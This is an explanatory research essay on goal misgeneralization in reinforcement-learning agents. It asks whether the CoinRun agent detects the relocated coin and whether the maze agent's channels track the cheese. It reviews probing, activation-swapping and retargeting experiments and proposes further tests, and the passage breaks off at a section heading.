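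The limited evidence about the actor's probabilities suggests that the coin hardly affects them. Trinh and colleagues' agent asked for help when it was uncertain about its next move. It asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of the level. However, this is evidence only about the actor's certainty, since a coin could change which action the actor prefers without changing how confident it is.

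### How many coins would a blind agent collect?

Counting coins is another way to look for sensitivity to them, but the result depends heavily on which blind agent researchers use for comparison.

Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than they calculated it would if the coin were invisible. If the calculation matches the agent's skill and habits, only the coin's visibility differs between the two cases, so the result suggests that coins slightly influenced the actor. In Shah and colleagues' similar test, however, hiding the coin made almost no difference. The effect is therefore small at most, and it may exist in only some agents.

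Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard *CoinRun* agent with the same amount of training as Langosco and colleagues' agent. It got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels, against 55.50% for an untrained baseline. The baseline switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right, and did nothing to avoid danger. A figure caption simplifies this to always going right. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores differ considerably from those of Langosco and colleagues, one of whom confirmed that the two papers used different baselines.

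Chance can't explain the gap of 3.63 points. If the baseline also played 50,000 levels, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31 points, so the gap is more than eleven times as large. But the two players differ in skill as well as in whatever they can see, and Armstrong and colleagues think skill may account for the gap.

Despite the gap, the trained agent could be running or jumping past a larger share of the coins it reaches than the baseline, which moves at random. For example, if the trained agent survived as far as the coin in 95% of levels and the baseline in 70%, the trained agent would collect $59.13/95\approx 62\%$ of the coins it reached and the baseline $55.50/70\approx 79\%$. These survival rates are invented, but without the real ones, the sign of the gap is weak evidence about whether the agent sees the coin.

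The same paper presents an agent that does pursue coins. Armstrong and colleagues' proprietary method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), compared images from ordinary levels with unlabelled images from the altered ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. After a human chose the coin function, the agent trained with that reward for another 100,000 time steps on altered levels. It then got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which pursued the average of the two functions without a human choice, got it in 65.42%.

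These results show that the score can detect coin-seeking when it occurs. The standard agent's lead over the baseline is less than a quarter of the ACE agent's. In one of the example levels, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent goes back for the coin.

The ACE agent may have built its coin detector during the extra 100,000 steps, even though they amount to only one two-thousandth of the original training. Its new reward function directly encouraged it to distinguish coins, and it had different inputs, including the two previous images and a bar encoding its last action. The short extra training therefore doesn't show that the standard agent already had a coin detector.

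A better behavioural test would offer the agent a choice. Brown and Young (2026) did this with maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They put two objects in each maze and recorded how often the agent reached each one first, or neither, over 100 episodes. The equivalent in CoinRun would be a fork with two equally safe routes to the right and a coin on one of them. Swapping the coin to the other route would reveal even a slight preference, without differences in survival affecting the result. If the agent had no preference, however, the test wouldn't show whether it couldn't perceive the coin or was indifferent to it.

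### A detector for a coin beside a wall

The network may have learned to detect a coin beside a wall, which would explain why the coin feature appears on ordinary levels and seems to disappear on altered ones. This hypothesis is inferred from several findings, and none of the studies tested it.

Training could not have discouraged a detector that depends on the coin's surroundings, and the third layer of Hilton's network takes in large enough patches to form one. The hypothesis also fits the false coin, which was next to a wall, and jbkjr and Langosco's finding that no feature responded to coins independently of their surroundings.

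The mixed features are harder to explain if the network responds only to coins beside walls. Moved coins should then seldom appear among the strongest patches, but they appeared for several features. Some of those coins may have been beside a step or a wall in the middle of the level, and Hilton's warning about extreme patches also applies here. A detector that responds strongly to coins beside a wall and weakly to coins elsewhere would fit better than one that doesn't respond to coins elsewhere at all.

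The coin's position in the image is a less likely explanation, at least while the agent is approaching. A moved coin ahead of the character is still in the right half of the image, where training coins appeared. Convolutional layers apply the same filters across the whole image, so the third layer should respond to the same patch in the same way wherever it is, apart from effects near the edges. The later dense layers have separate weights for each position. Once the character has passed the coin, the coin signal reaches weights that never received one during training, so it may have no effect there even if the detector works.

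The possibilities make different predictions about a coin in the open and a coin beside a wall:

| What the network learned | Coin feature, coin in the open | Critic's estimate, coin in the open | Critic's estimate, coin added beside a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects any coin and values it anywhere | Responds | Rises | Rises |
| Detects any coin but values it only beside a wall | Responds | No change | Rises |
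| Detects only a coin beside a wall | Silent | No change | Rises |
| Values the wall alone | Either | No change | No change |

The 2021 attributions for Hilton's network are evidence against the first row, but they can't distinguish the second from the third. Langosco and colleagues' comparison best fits the fourth row for their own network. If that row is correct, even a perfect coin detector would not affect the critic's estimate. Distinguishing the second row from the third would require pasting a coin into the open part of an otherwise unchanged image, with the speed display intact, and measuring the coin feature directly.

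## Can the coin be read from the agent's hidden layers?

No one has yet shown whether a moved coin can be read from a CoinRun agent's hidden layers. Trinh and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. Their evidence is indirect because it comes from an anomaly detector and a helper agent, neither of which they trained to find coins. A linear probe would test the claim directly, but nobody seems to have published one for the coin in 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent study, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares heat maps and image reconstructions for five CoinRun agents, each trained on ten levels for a million steps.

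### Looking for the coin as an anomaly

Trinh and colleagues paired the usual misgeneralizing agent with an expert trained on levels with the coin in random places. The misgeneralizing agent plays the altered levels, but at any time step it can ask the expert to choose its action for that step. The researchers ran 1,000 levels with each rule for deciding when to ask.

When rules based on the agent's uncertainty made it ask for help too late, the researchers tried to detect the misplaced coin as an anomaly using Deep-SVDD. This method trains a network to map images from ordinary levels as close as possible to a single point. A new image that lands far from that point gets a high anomaly score, and the agent asks for help. One version used the raw image, and another used the agent's penultimate layer, the last one before the outputs. In the standard network for these games, this layer condenses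 the final channels into 256 numbers, according to *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026).

Neither version clearly beat asking for help at random moments. The agent using the penultimate layer asked for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level.

This is weak evidence that the layer lacks information about the coin, because the version that used raw images did worse, and those certainly show the coin. Also, only the combination of a coin and no end wall is new. Ordinary levels produce many images with a coin and many without, so Deep-SVDD learns to map both kinds close to the same point.

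A signal can also be easy to read from a layer but contribute little to its variation. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) studied a small world model, a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. A linear probe could detect whether the model's recent predictions had been going wrong. The probe's direction was about 88 degrees from the 50 directions in which the activations varied most, so a method that examined only those 50 would have missed it. Deep-SVDD isn't limited to high-variance directions, but nothing in its training makes it preserve a small coin signal.

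### A helper trained on the altered levels

To find out how well asking for help could work, Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper policies on the altered levels themselves. One took raw images as input, and the other took the first agent's penultimate layer. At each step, the helper chose between the first agent's action and the expert's, and it earned a reward when the character reached the coin. Both helpers did far better than all the other rules, and better than the expert playing alone.

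| Helper's input | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| First agent's penultimate layer | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw raw images asked only when there was a coin. The other helper tended to ask near ledges, where the first agent might otherwise jump over a coin. Many coins in the helper's training levels lay on ledges, so this strategy works even for a helper that cannot detect coins. Trinh and colleagues infer that the penultimate layer does not capture whether there is a coin. They suggest this is because PPO generally fails to capture things that are not immediately relevant to reward.

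Both helpers had the same reward and the same expert, but only one learned to look for coins. If the coin were as easy to read from the penultimate layer as from the image, they would probably have learned similar strategies. The coin signal in that layer is therefore likely to be weak or hard to extract, but it may still exist.

A helper, like the CoinRun agent itself, learns whatever earns reward and may ignore the rest of its input. Once the second helper was doing well by asking near ledges, it had little more to gain from a faint coin signal. A probe trained to report coins can't do well by tracking ledges instead.

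Trinh and colleagues also looked at only one hidden layer, the penultimate one. In a network without memory, everything that reaches the actor and critic passes through this layer, so it is the right place to check whether the coin could affect behaviour. But the agent could detect the coin even if this layer shows no sign of it, because earlier layers may discard information that isn't used to compute the outputs. In Hilton and colleagues' network, for example, the coin feature was in the third of five convolutional layers.

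### Why did the second helper ask less when there was a coin?

The second helper asked less than half as often when the coin was present. If its input had contained nothing related to the coin, the two rates should have been about equal. The penultimate layer must therefore carry some information correlated with the coin's presence, although it could be about the surroundings rather than the coin itself.

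Suppose, with invented numbers, that the helper ignores coins and asks 22% of the time near ledges and 2% of the time elsewhere. If 57% of the images without a coin are near a ledge, it asks in 13.4% of them. If 20% of the images with a coin are near a ledge, it asks in 6% of them. Trinh and colleagues report almost exactly these rates.

But this requires ledges to be rarer when there is a coin, which fits badly with many coins lying on ledges. If the helper responded only to ledges, it should, if anything, ask more often around coins. Other differences between the two sets of images could explain the gap. For example, images without a coin include the start of most levels and the stretch after the character has passed the coin. The helper may also detect some coins and leave the first agent in control when it is already heading straight for one. Deleting the coin from the same images and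 checking whether the helper's probability of asking changes would help to settle this.

### How a linear probe would work

A linear probe for the coin takes the activations $a$ from one layer and computes

$$p(\text{coin})=\sigma(w\cdot a+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The network stays frozen while training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ comes close to 1 for images with a coin and close to 0 for images without one. The probe's accuracy on new levels measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts whether the image contains a coin. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to read an agent's plans in the box-pushing game Sokoban. The final probes were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

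High probe accuracy would not be enough to show that the hidden layers represent the coin, because a probe can use anything correlated with it. On ordinary levels, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the end wall. Moving the coins breaks that link, but they still appear only where the character can reach them, which a probe could also use. The cleanest solution is to compare pairs of images that are identical except that the coin is deleted from one. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* used a similar method with an agent that collects keys and gems. It replayed the same path through the same maze with different objects at the end, and found that one channel was active every time, at a level that depended on the object.

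Researchers also need two comparisons to interpret the probe's accuracy. If they shuffle the labels, accuracy on new levels should fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the test is flawed. They should also probe an untrained network of the same design, because random filters preserve much of the image, which might include a bright yellow coin. Only higher accuracy on the trained network than on the untrained one would show that training made the coin easier to read.

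Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used both controls and also trained probes on raw pixels. The scores are values of $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, a linear probe on a world model called IRIS recovered the ball's horizontal position with a score of 0.85. The scores were −0.51 with shuffled labels, −1.21 with an untrained model and −1.31 with raw pixels, so the ball's position was much easier to read from the trained model. The paddle's position scored 0.9994 in the model but also 0.9989 in the raw pixels, so its high score is almost no evidence of what the model had learned.

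*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports the same problem with a PPO agent in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Probes on the agent's activations were good at predicting things like the next item it would gather, but so were probes on its raw observations. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not make the agent pursue different goals.

#### Which layers, which probes and which images

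The best layer to probe varies between networks. In one robot-control network, *ProbeAct* (2026) found that object positions were easiest to read in the early to middle layers and became harder to read in deeper ones. In another, *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the target's position appeared on the instruction and final tokens only between layers 12 and 21. A coin probe should therefore cover every layer. It should also preserve the layout of the image, because averaging over the whole image would dilute the signal from something as small as a coin. *ProbeAct* got better results at every layer from a 4 × 4 grid of image regions than from a whole-image average.

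A linear probe can fail even though the information is there. In one late layer of DIAMOND, the other world model that Zhang tested, a linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while a small neural network scored 0.91. A powerful enough probe has the opposite problem, because it could learn to recognise coins by itself from raw pixels. Researchers should report both kinds of probe, with the same controls for each.

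Probe results also depend on where the images come from. An agent's own play samples situations unevenly, and for a CoinRun agent it would consist largely of running right. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tested probes on random play as well as on its agents' own play, and found that in ten of its tasks, uneven coverage in the agents' own play had made the probes look better than they were.

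Finally, researchers should test a probe trained on coins beside the end wall on coins in the open. If it fails, but a new probe trained on coins in the open succeeds, the layer represents coins differently in the two positions. If the new probe also fails, that would support the hypothesis that the network detects only coins beside walls.

### A coin that is readable but unused

Even a perfect coin probe would not show whether the agent uses the coin. In an invented example, the penultimate layer has two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the agent can only run right or jump. A coin adds 1 to both activations. The probe computes $\sigma(4h_1+4h_2-20)$ and correctly detects whether each image contains a coin.

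Actor A runs right with probability $\sigma(h_1-h_2)$, and actor B with probability $\sigma(h_1-0.5h_2)$:

| Image | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Probe: coin present | Actor A: run right | Actor B: run right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ground, no coin | 3 | 1 | 2% | 88% | 92% |
| Clear ground, coin | 4 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Gap ahead, no coin | 1 | 3 | 2% | 12% | 38% |
| Gap ahead, coin | 2 | 4 | 98% | 12% | 50% |

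The coin changes both of actor A's inputs, but the changes cancel out and its behaviour stays the same. The coin does change actor B's behaviour, by as much as 12 percentage points at the gap. Both agents have the same penultimate layer, so their probe results are identical. They can be told apart only by comparing the actors' outputs with and without the coin.

### The same gap in trained networks

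Models with similar probe scores can perform very differently. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a world model on a block-pushing task. A planner chose the actions whose predicted result was closest to the goal, measured as a distance between activations. Probes recovered the state and the actions about equally well from every version, with scores differing by at most 0.03, but the success rate ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The versions differed in how well distances between activations matched real progress.

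In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) added noise to the predictions that a planner used to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. The reward fell, even though probes could still decode the state perfectly.

Other researchers have tested whether a network uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations directly. They usually delete the probe's direction, much as Hilton and colleagues deleted the saw feature. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tried this on networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and the effects were about as small as those of deleting random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated a model's activations into many features. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, whereas removing features that both relied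 on flipped the model's output much more often.

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small PPO agent that has to guess which of three corridors its partner will take. A probe reading the partner's corridor from the agent's activations scored 0.344, about chance, at first and 0.903 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's direction to the activations slightly shifted the agent's next move but didn't change its longer-term behaviour.

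But failing to change behaviour this way does not prove that the network ignores the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that a layer can store the same fact twice. If the probe reads one copy, deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the other copy for the network. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe trained after the deletion recovered the original accuracy. Jiang then kept deleting directions until no linear probe could beat chance. In two pretrained models this removed 71% and 89% of the task accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 3%. The Sudoku and maze networks could therefore have shown small effects either because they don't use the information or because they have another copy of it.

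Evidence that a network does use a signal can also be misleading. Aadithiyan reports that deleting the probe's direction affected the probe's own score more than deleting any of 50 random directions, but that score was bound to change. The world model's next-step prediction error didn't clearly change in any of five training runs. Zhang found that moving IRIS's activations further along a probe's direction changed its predictions more, but that would be true of almost any direction. Zhang's more informative finding is that moving them along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of moving them along the ball's.

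Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter standard in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They made one edit to the state of a model of two colliding objects, then required the model's next 12 predictions to follow the intended new path without disturbing unrelated quantities. Edits to an object's velocity passed, but edits to its position failed the checks for unintended effects.

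### Robots that reach for the old place

The closest parallel to the moved coin comes from robot arms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. When the researchers made the requested object trade places with another, five policies almost always reached for the place where the requested object had been in training, and the sixth, π0.5, usually did.

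Inside π0.5, however, the attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place. Attention measures which parts of the input the network draws on. This did not happen in π0, an earlier policy from the same family. The researchers then separately cut two routes from the instruction to the action, one through the image and one that bypasses it. With both routes intact, π0.5 had reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Cutting the route through the image reduced that to zero, while cutting the direct route raised it to 64.

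π0.5 was therefore registering the object's new place and using it, but a learned association between the name and the old place usually won. In π0, neither cut produced a single reach to the moved object. That looks more like a perceptual failure, although attention is not a complete record of what a network registers. Two CoinRun agents that run past the same coin could differ in the same way.

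A probe alone would have been weak evidence here. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that linear probes could identify the requested object almost perfectly in π0.5 and another policy, GR00T N1.7, even though neither policy reliably went to it. But those probes read the network's representation of the instruction, which names the object, so they don't show that either policy had found the object in the image.

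### What a decisive coin probe would involve

Researchers could first test, without a probe, whether the agent uses the coin. They could take images from altered levels, delete the coin from a copy of each, and compare the actor's probabilities and the critic's estimate with and without it. As a control, they should paste a harmless patch of about the same size into the same spot. If the coin changes the outputs no more than the patch does, the agent isn't using the coin in those images.

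Next they would train probes at every layer, with the controls above, on coins beside walls and coins in the open. Wherever a probe could read the coin, they would erase that information with Jiang's method, check the erasure with a new probe, and measure whether the coin still affected the outputs. They could also copy the coin's contribution into the activations for the image without it, much as Mini and colleagues swapped channel activations between mazes. They should run all these tests on more than one network, including Hilton and colleagues' published one, because the critics in the existing studies seem to respond differently to the coin.

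If a coin in the open were no easier to read from any layer of the trained network than from an untrained one, the failure would very probably be perceptual. If the coin were readable from the middle layers but not the penultimate one, the network would be detecting it and then discarding that information. If the coin were still readable from the penultimate layer but the information didn't affect the actor, the agent would be like actor A. If the information did make the actor more likely to go for the coin, but not enough to overcome the habit of running right, the agent would be like π0.5.

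## Does the maze agent register where the cheese is?

The maze agent does register where the cheese is, at least in the network trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares (n = 5). About halfway through this network, eleven of the 128 channels track the cheese's position, even in places where it never appeared during training. When Mini and colleagues changed the activations in these channels in 2023, the mouse often went somewhere else, so the network uses them. Nobody has evidence this direct for the coin in CoinRun. But the result concerns one network, and there are good reasons not to extend it to the network trained with the cheese always in the same square.

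### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, found the first of these channels by eye while looking through those that differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. In channel 55, the activations were positive where the cheese lay and negative elsewhere. He then set the channel to zero in dozens of mazes. According to Mini and colleagues, this reliably made the mouse seek the cheese a little less and had no other effect on its behaviour.

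When the researchers moved the cheese in a maze editor, the positive spot in channel 55 moved with it. They found ten more channels in the same layer that visibly did the same (numbers 7, 8, 42, 44, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113). The spot shows the cheese's position only approximately, because the channel has 16×16 activations for a full game board of 25×25 squares, so each activation covers a little more than one and a half squares in each direction.

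The moving spot in channel 55 remains when the cheese leaves the top-right corner, so the maze network has not learned to detect cheese only near that corner. This rules out the kind of failure suspected in CoinRun, where the network may detect a coin only when it is beside a wall.

The eleven channels do not all affect the mouse in the same way. Forcing a high value into channel 88 has much the same effect as forcing one into channel 55. Doing so in channel 42 has a different effect, which seems to be confined to certain parts of the maze.

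A search by eye can miss channels that respond to the cheese only faintly, or only in combination with others. It can also pick out channels that respond to several other things as well as the cheese. Even when a spot of activation follows the cheese, later layers may not use that information.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

Mini and colleagues tested both points with a method called resampling, which replaces some of the network's activations with those it produces for a different maze. It works as follows:

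1. Run the network on maze A and record the probability of each action.
2. Generate maze B, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same place. Run the network on maze B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
3. Run the network on maze A again. When the computation reaches the layer with the eleven channels, overwrite them with the values from maze B, and leave the other 117 channels alone.
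4. Let the later layers finish as usual, and compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
5. Repeat the procedure with a maze B whose cheese is in a different place.

If the eleven channels carry only the position of the cheese, the swap in step 3 should not change the mouse's behavior, because the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. In that case, the swap in step 5 should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved to its place in maze B. If later layers don't use the channels, neither swap should have any effect.

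Mini and colleagues looked at the fork, the square where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. Across 200 mazes, swapping in channels from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. With 200 mazes in each condition, the margin of error on the 29-point gap is about 8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The channels therefore carry the cheese's position, and the actor's choice depends on it.

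Even a perfect swap would not change the action at every fork, because the new position may lie down the same branch as the old one, or the mouse may head for the corner in both cases. The 40% is therefore not necessarily low, and should be compared with how often the top action changes when the real cheese moves to the new position.

In the examples, the mouse also sometimes ignores cheese that exists only in the swapped channels. It went to where that cheese had been when the channels came from a maze with the cheese near the top-right corner. But when the cheese had been in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, much as it often does with real cheese that far away.

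#### The weaker result for whole mazes

Mini and colleagues also measured the swap's effect across whole mazes. They computed the action probabilities at every open square, with and without the swap, and averaged the size of the change over the first 30 mazes. For comparison, they did the same with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
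|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a difference of 0.38 points for the eleven channels and practically none for the others, which supports the claim that those eleven track the cheese.

The figure of 0.88% is harder to reconcile with the idea that they track only the cheese's location. If they did, swapping between mazes with the cheese in the same place would change nothing, but it produced 70% as much change as swapping between mazes with the cheese in random places. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, thought the numbers were a bit weaker than the hypothesis would predict.

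Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have selected channels with unusually large effects on behaviour. The results for channel 55 alone fit this suggestion. Swapping it changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with it elsewhere, compared with 0.06% in both cases for channel 52, which they picked at random. Such a selection could explain why 0.88% is higher than the 0.60% for random channels, but not why it is well above zero. The channels must carry information about something other than the position of the cheese, perhaps the walls near it, which differ from maze to maze.

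The average can also understate a swap's effect, because most squares in a maze are in corridors where the mouse has no real choice. Suppose a swap shifts the probabilities by 50 percentage points at one fork and changes nothing elsewhere. In a maze with 150 open squares, the average change is only $50/150\approx 0.33$ points, although the mouse may now go to a completely different place. One reader of the original post suggested using the mouse's long-run movements through the maze to give more weight to the changes that matter.

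Together, the two results support a modest version of the claim. The eleven channels carry the cheese's position, and the actor uses it, but they also carry something else that has a weaker influence on the choice at the fork.

### Steering the mouse with one activation

If later layers read the position of the cheese from these channels, a false signal should draw the mouse to a place with no cheese. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and leaving the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, which they call retargeting, and sometimes ignored the real cheese.

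In a variation, they replaced all the other activations in channel 55 with one constant negative value, which erased the channel's response to the real cheese. The false spot still attracted the mouse about as well, so the positive spot seems to matter much more than the pattern of negative values around it. The real cheese became only slightly less attractive, presumably because other channels still registered it.

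#### How well retargeting works

To measure retargeting, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to a chosen square and calculated how strongly the mouse favoured each step along it. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path to each square. If the path has $t$ steps, and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the mouse takes the correct action $a_i$ when it is at square $s_i$, the normalized path probability is

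$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

The measure is the geometric mean of the step probabilities. For a path of three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.243 and the measure is its cube root, about 0.62. Without the root, distant squares would get tiny scores just because the mouse takes more steps to reach them.

The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes, targeted every open square in turn and averaged the results. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

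These numbers are not success rates. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse takes the correct action with probability 0.99 at all of them except one fork, where it takes the correct turn only 5% of the time. The measure is then

$$(0.99^{19}\times 0.05)^{1/20}\approx 0.85,$$

although the mouse almost always goes the wrong way. A high average can therefore hide failures at the few squares where the mouse has to choose. For the same reason, the small gain from 0.647 to 0.695 could reflect a considerable improvement at forks or a slight one everywhere.

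In the discussion under the original post, a reader asked how often the team could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. One of the researchers estimated off the cuff that editing about eleven activations would work around 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right.

#### Why real cheese works better

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either kind of edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also registers the cheese outside the eleven channels. That would not be surprising, since when Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature from their CoinRun agent, it still avoided many saws.

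But the edits may have done worse partly because they imitate the cheese signal poorly, rather than because the search missed some detectors. Real cheese produces a different pattern in each of the eleven channels, and later layers learned to respond to those patterns. The edit puts the same number, which the researchers chose by trial and error, into one position in each channel.

An experiment could separate these explanations by leaving the real cheese in the maze and overwriting all eleven channels with their values from the same maze without cheese. If the mouse still turned towards the cheese, the network would have to be registering it elsewhere. The experiments on channel 55 alone show only that the network doesn't depend on any one channel.

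The size of the edit is another concern. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes similar edits to an agent that collects keys and a gem. Most of the edits that redirected this agent used values well above 99.9% of the channel's normal activations, so they may work through connections that play little part in ordinary behaviour. The same could be true of the maze agent if +5.5 is unusually high for channel 55.

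Resampling is better evidence on this point because every value it puts into the network comes from an actual maze. Retargeting also shows that a signal in one channel can be enough to attract the mouse. The two methods have different weaknesses but agree, so the network very likely uses these channels to find the cheese in ordinary play.

### Registered but not always obeyed

The n = 5 network meets the strictest of the four standards for seeing because it has a cheese detector, and changing the detector changes what the mouse does. The mouse still sometimes walks past the cheese.

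Retargeting raised the path probability on average at every distance, but it worked less well for squares far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. The edit put the same +5.5 into channel 55 wherever the target was, so a weak signal in that channel can't explain the difference. Later layers must either have given less weight to signals from distant squares or have received stronger signals for going elsewhere.

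Real cheese, however, might produce a weaker signal in the eleven channels when it lies far from the corner, in which case part of the failure would be perceptual. The researchers could check this by comparing the signal's strength in mazes where the mouse reaches the cheese and mazes where it walks past.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), another study of the same network, found that some information about the cheese reaches the last convolutional layer, but not reliably. It describes channels there that seem to indicate a direction to move in. The activations of channel 121, for example, tend to have a large sum when the path to the cheese leads up. When the cheese was in the top-right 5 × 5 squares and the sum was above 30, the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, a high sum predicted its direction much less reliably, and such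 channels often indicated the way to the top-right corner instead.

The same study changed the values of channel 121 in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This shows that the channel contributes to the failure, but it is weaker evidence about whether the mouse registers the cheese. A change that weakens the mouse's tendency to move upwards could send it to the bottom right more often even if it did not register the cheese.

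### The network whose cheese never moved

None of this shows that the n = 1 network registers the cheese. That network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, so it could earn every reward by going there, without looking for the cheese. For the n = 5 network, reaching the 5 × 5 corner region wasn't enough to earn the reward, because it still had to find which open square there held the cheese. One of the researchers drew the same contrast in the discussion under the post.

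The usual CoinRun agent is closer to the fixed-square network in this respect, because its coin was always at the end of the level. The eleven channels show that a misgeneralizing agent can have a working target detector, but they are weak evidence that an agent that never needed to look for its target has one.

The two networks also behave differently. Mini and colleagues studied how distances in the maze affect the mouse's choice in thirteen of the fifteen networks, n = 3 to n = 15. They left out n = 1 and n = 2 because these mice did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. The n = 2 mouse saw cheese in at most four squares during training, so it could have found the cheese by visiting them all.

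Total neglect of distant cheese fits blindness and indifference equally well, so only evidence from inside these networks can tell which it is.

#### What probes found in the fixed-square network

The most direct evidence comes from *High-level interpretability* (2023), which compares the fixed-square network with two others of the same design, one trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares and one untrained. The researchers trained linear probes on most of the convolutional layers, typically using 1,500 images of mazes with the cheese in varied places. One kind of probe used a single position in a layer to predict whether the cheese was there. Guessing would score 0.5.

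In the middle and later layers, the probes located the cheese better in the 15 × 15 network than in either of the others. This fits the idea that a network keeps track of the cheese only if its training requires it to find the cheese. The researchers also added a red gem to the mazes. In the 15 × 15 network, the gem's location was harder to read than the cheese's, and the network seemed to keep about as much information about it as the untrained network did. (The gem was also harder to read from the original image, so the comparison with the cheese isn't quite fair.)

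Even the untrained network scored above 0.5, partly because its skip connections carry earlier signals forward, so the fixed-square network probably retains some information about the cheese despite its lower scores. The post does not discuss whether the fixed-square network scored higher than the untrained one.

The probe scores show only that the cheese's location is harder to extract from the fixed-square network than from the 15 × 15 one. The post originally treated them as a measure of how much information the activations contain about the cheese, but a reader pointed out that this can't be right, because no layer can contain more of that information than the image itself.

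The researchers also did not change any activations, so their results can't show whether the fixed-square network uses whatever trace of the cheese remains.

#### Looking for a cheese channel by eye

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks for channels that respond to the cheese. In the first layer, single channels responded to walls, paths and corners, but none singled out the mouse or the cheese. Slightly deeper, several channels responded near the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese because it was always in a similar place, or that it may identify the cheese only in deeper layers.

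They also grouped the positions in the first layer according to all 64 channels at once. The positions around the cheese now stood apart from the walls and the floor. This shows little more than that the cheese has its own colour, since a first-layer filter covers only 3 × 3 pixels. But it illustrates that a layer can distinguish the cheese even when no single channel does. When Trim and Grayston tried the same method on the layer where Mini and colleagues had found channel 55, the groups were too unclear to interpret.

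They don't specify which of the fifteen networks they examined. If it was the n = 5 network, they could have found no cheese channel in the early layers even though there are eleven in later layers. If it was the fixed-square network, not finding one is weak evidence that the network has none, although their results from the deepest layers they examined are too unclear to settle the matter.

Nobody seems to have published a search of the fixed-square network's channels like the one that found channel 55, or used resampling or retargeting on that network. It would be easy to repeat the search by moving the cheese in otherwise identical mazes and checking whether any of the 128 channels track its position. An even simpler test would be to delete the cheese and check whether the actor's probabilities change. If they did, the network would be registering the cheese and using it, at least slightly.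 If they didn't, the channel search would still be necessary.

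## If the maze agent registers the cheese, why does it walk past?

The n = 5 mouse is more likely to walk past the cheese when the cheese is far from the top-right corner, or far from the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Eleven channels halfway through the network still track the cheese's position in those cases. The mouse therefore probably ignores the cheese mostly because of later layers, where the signal from the cheese competes with whatever draws the mouse to the corner.

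### What predicts the choice at the fork

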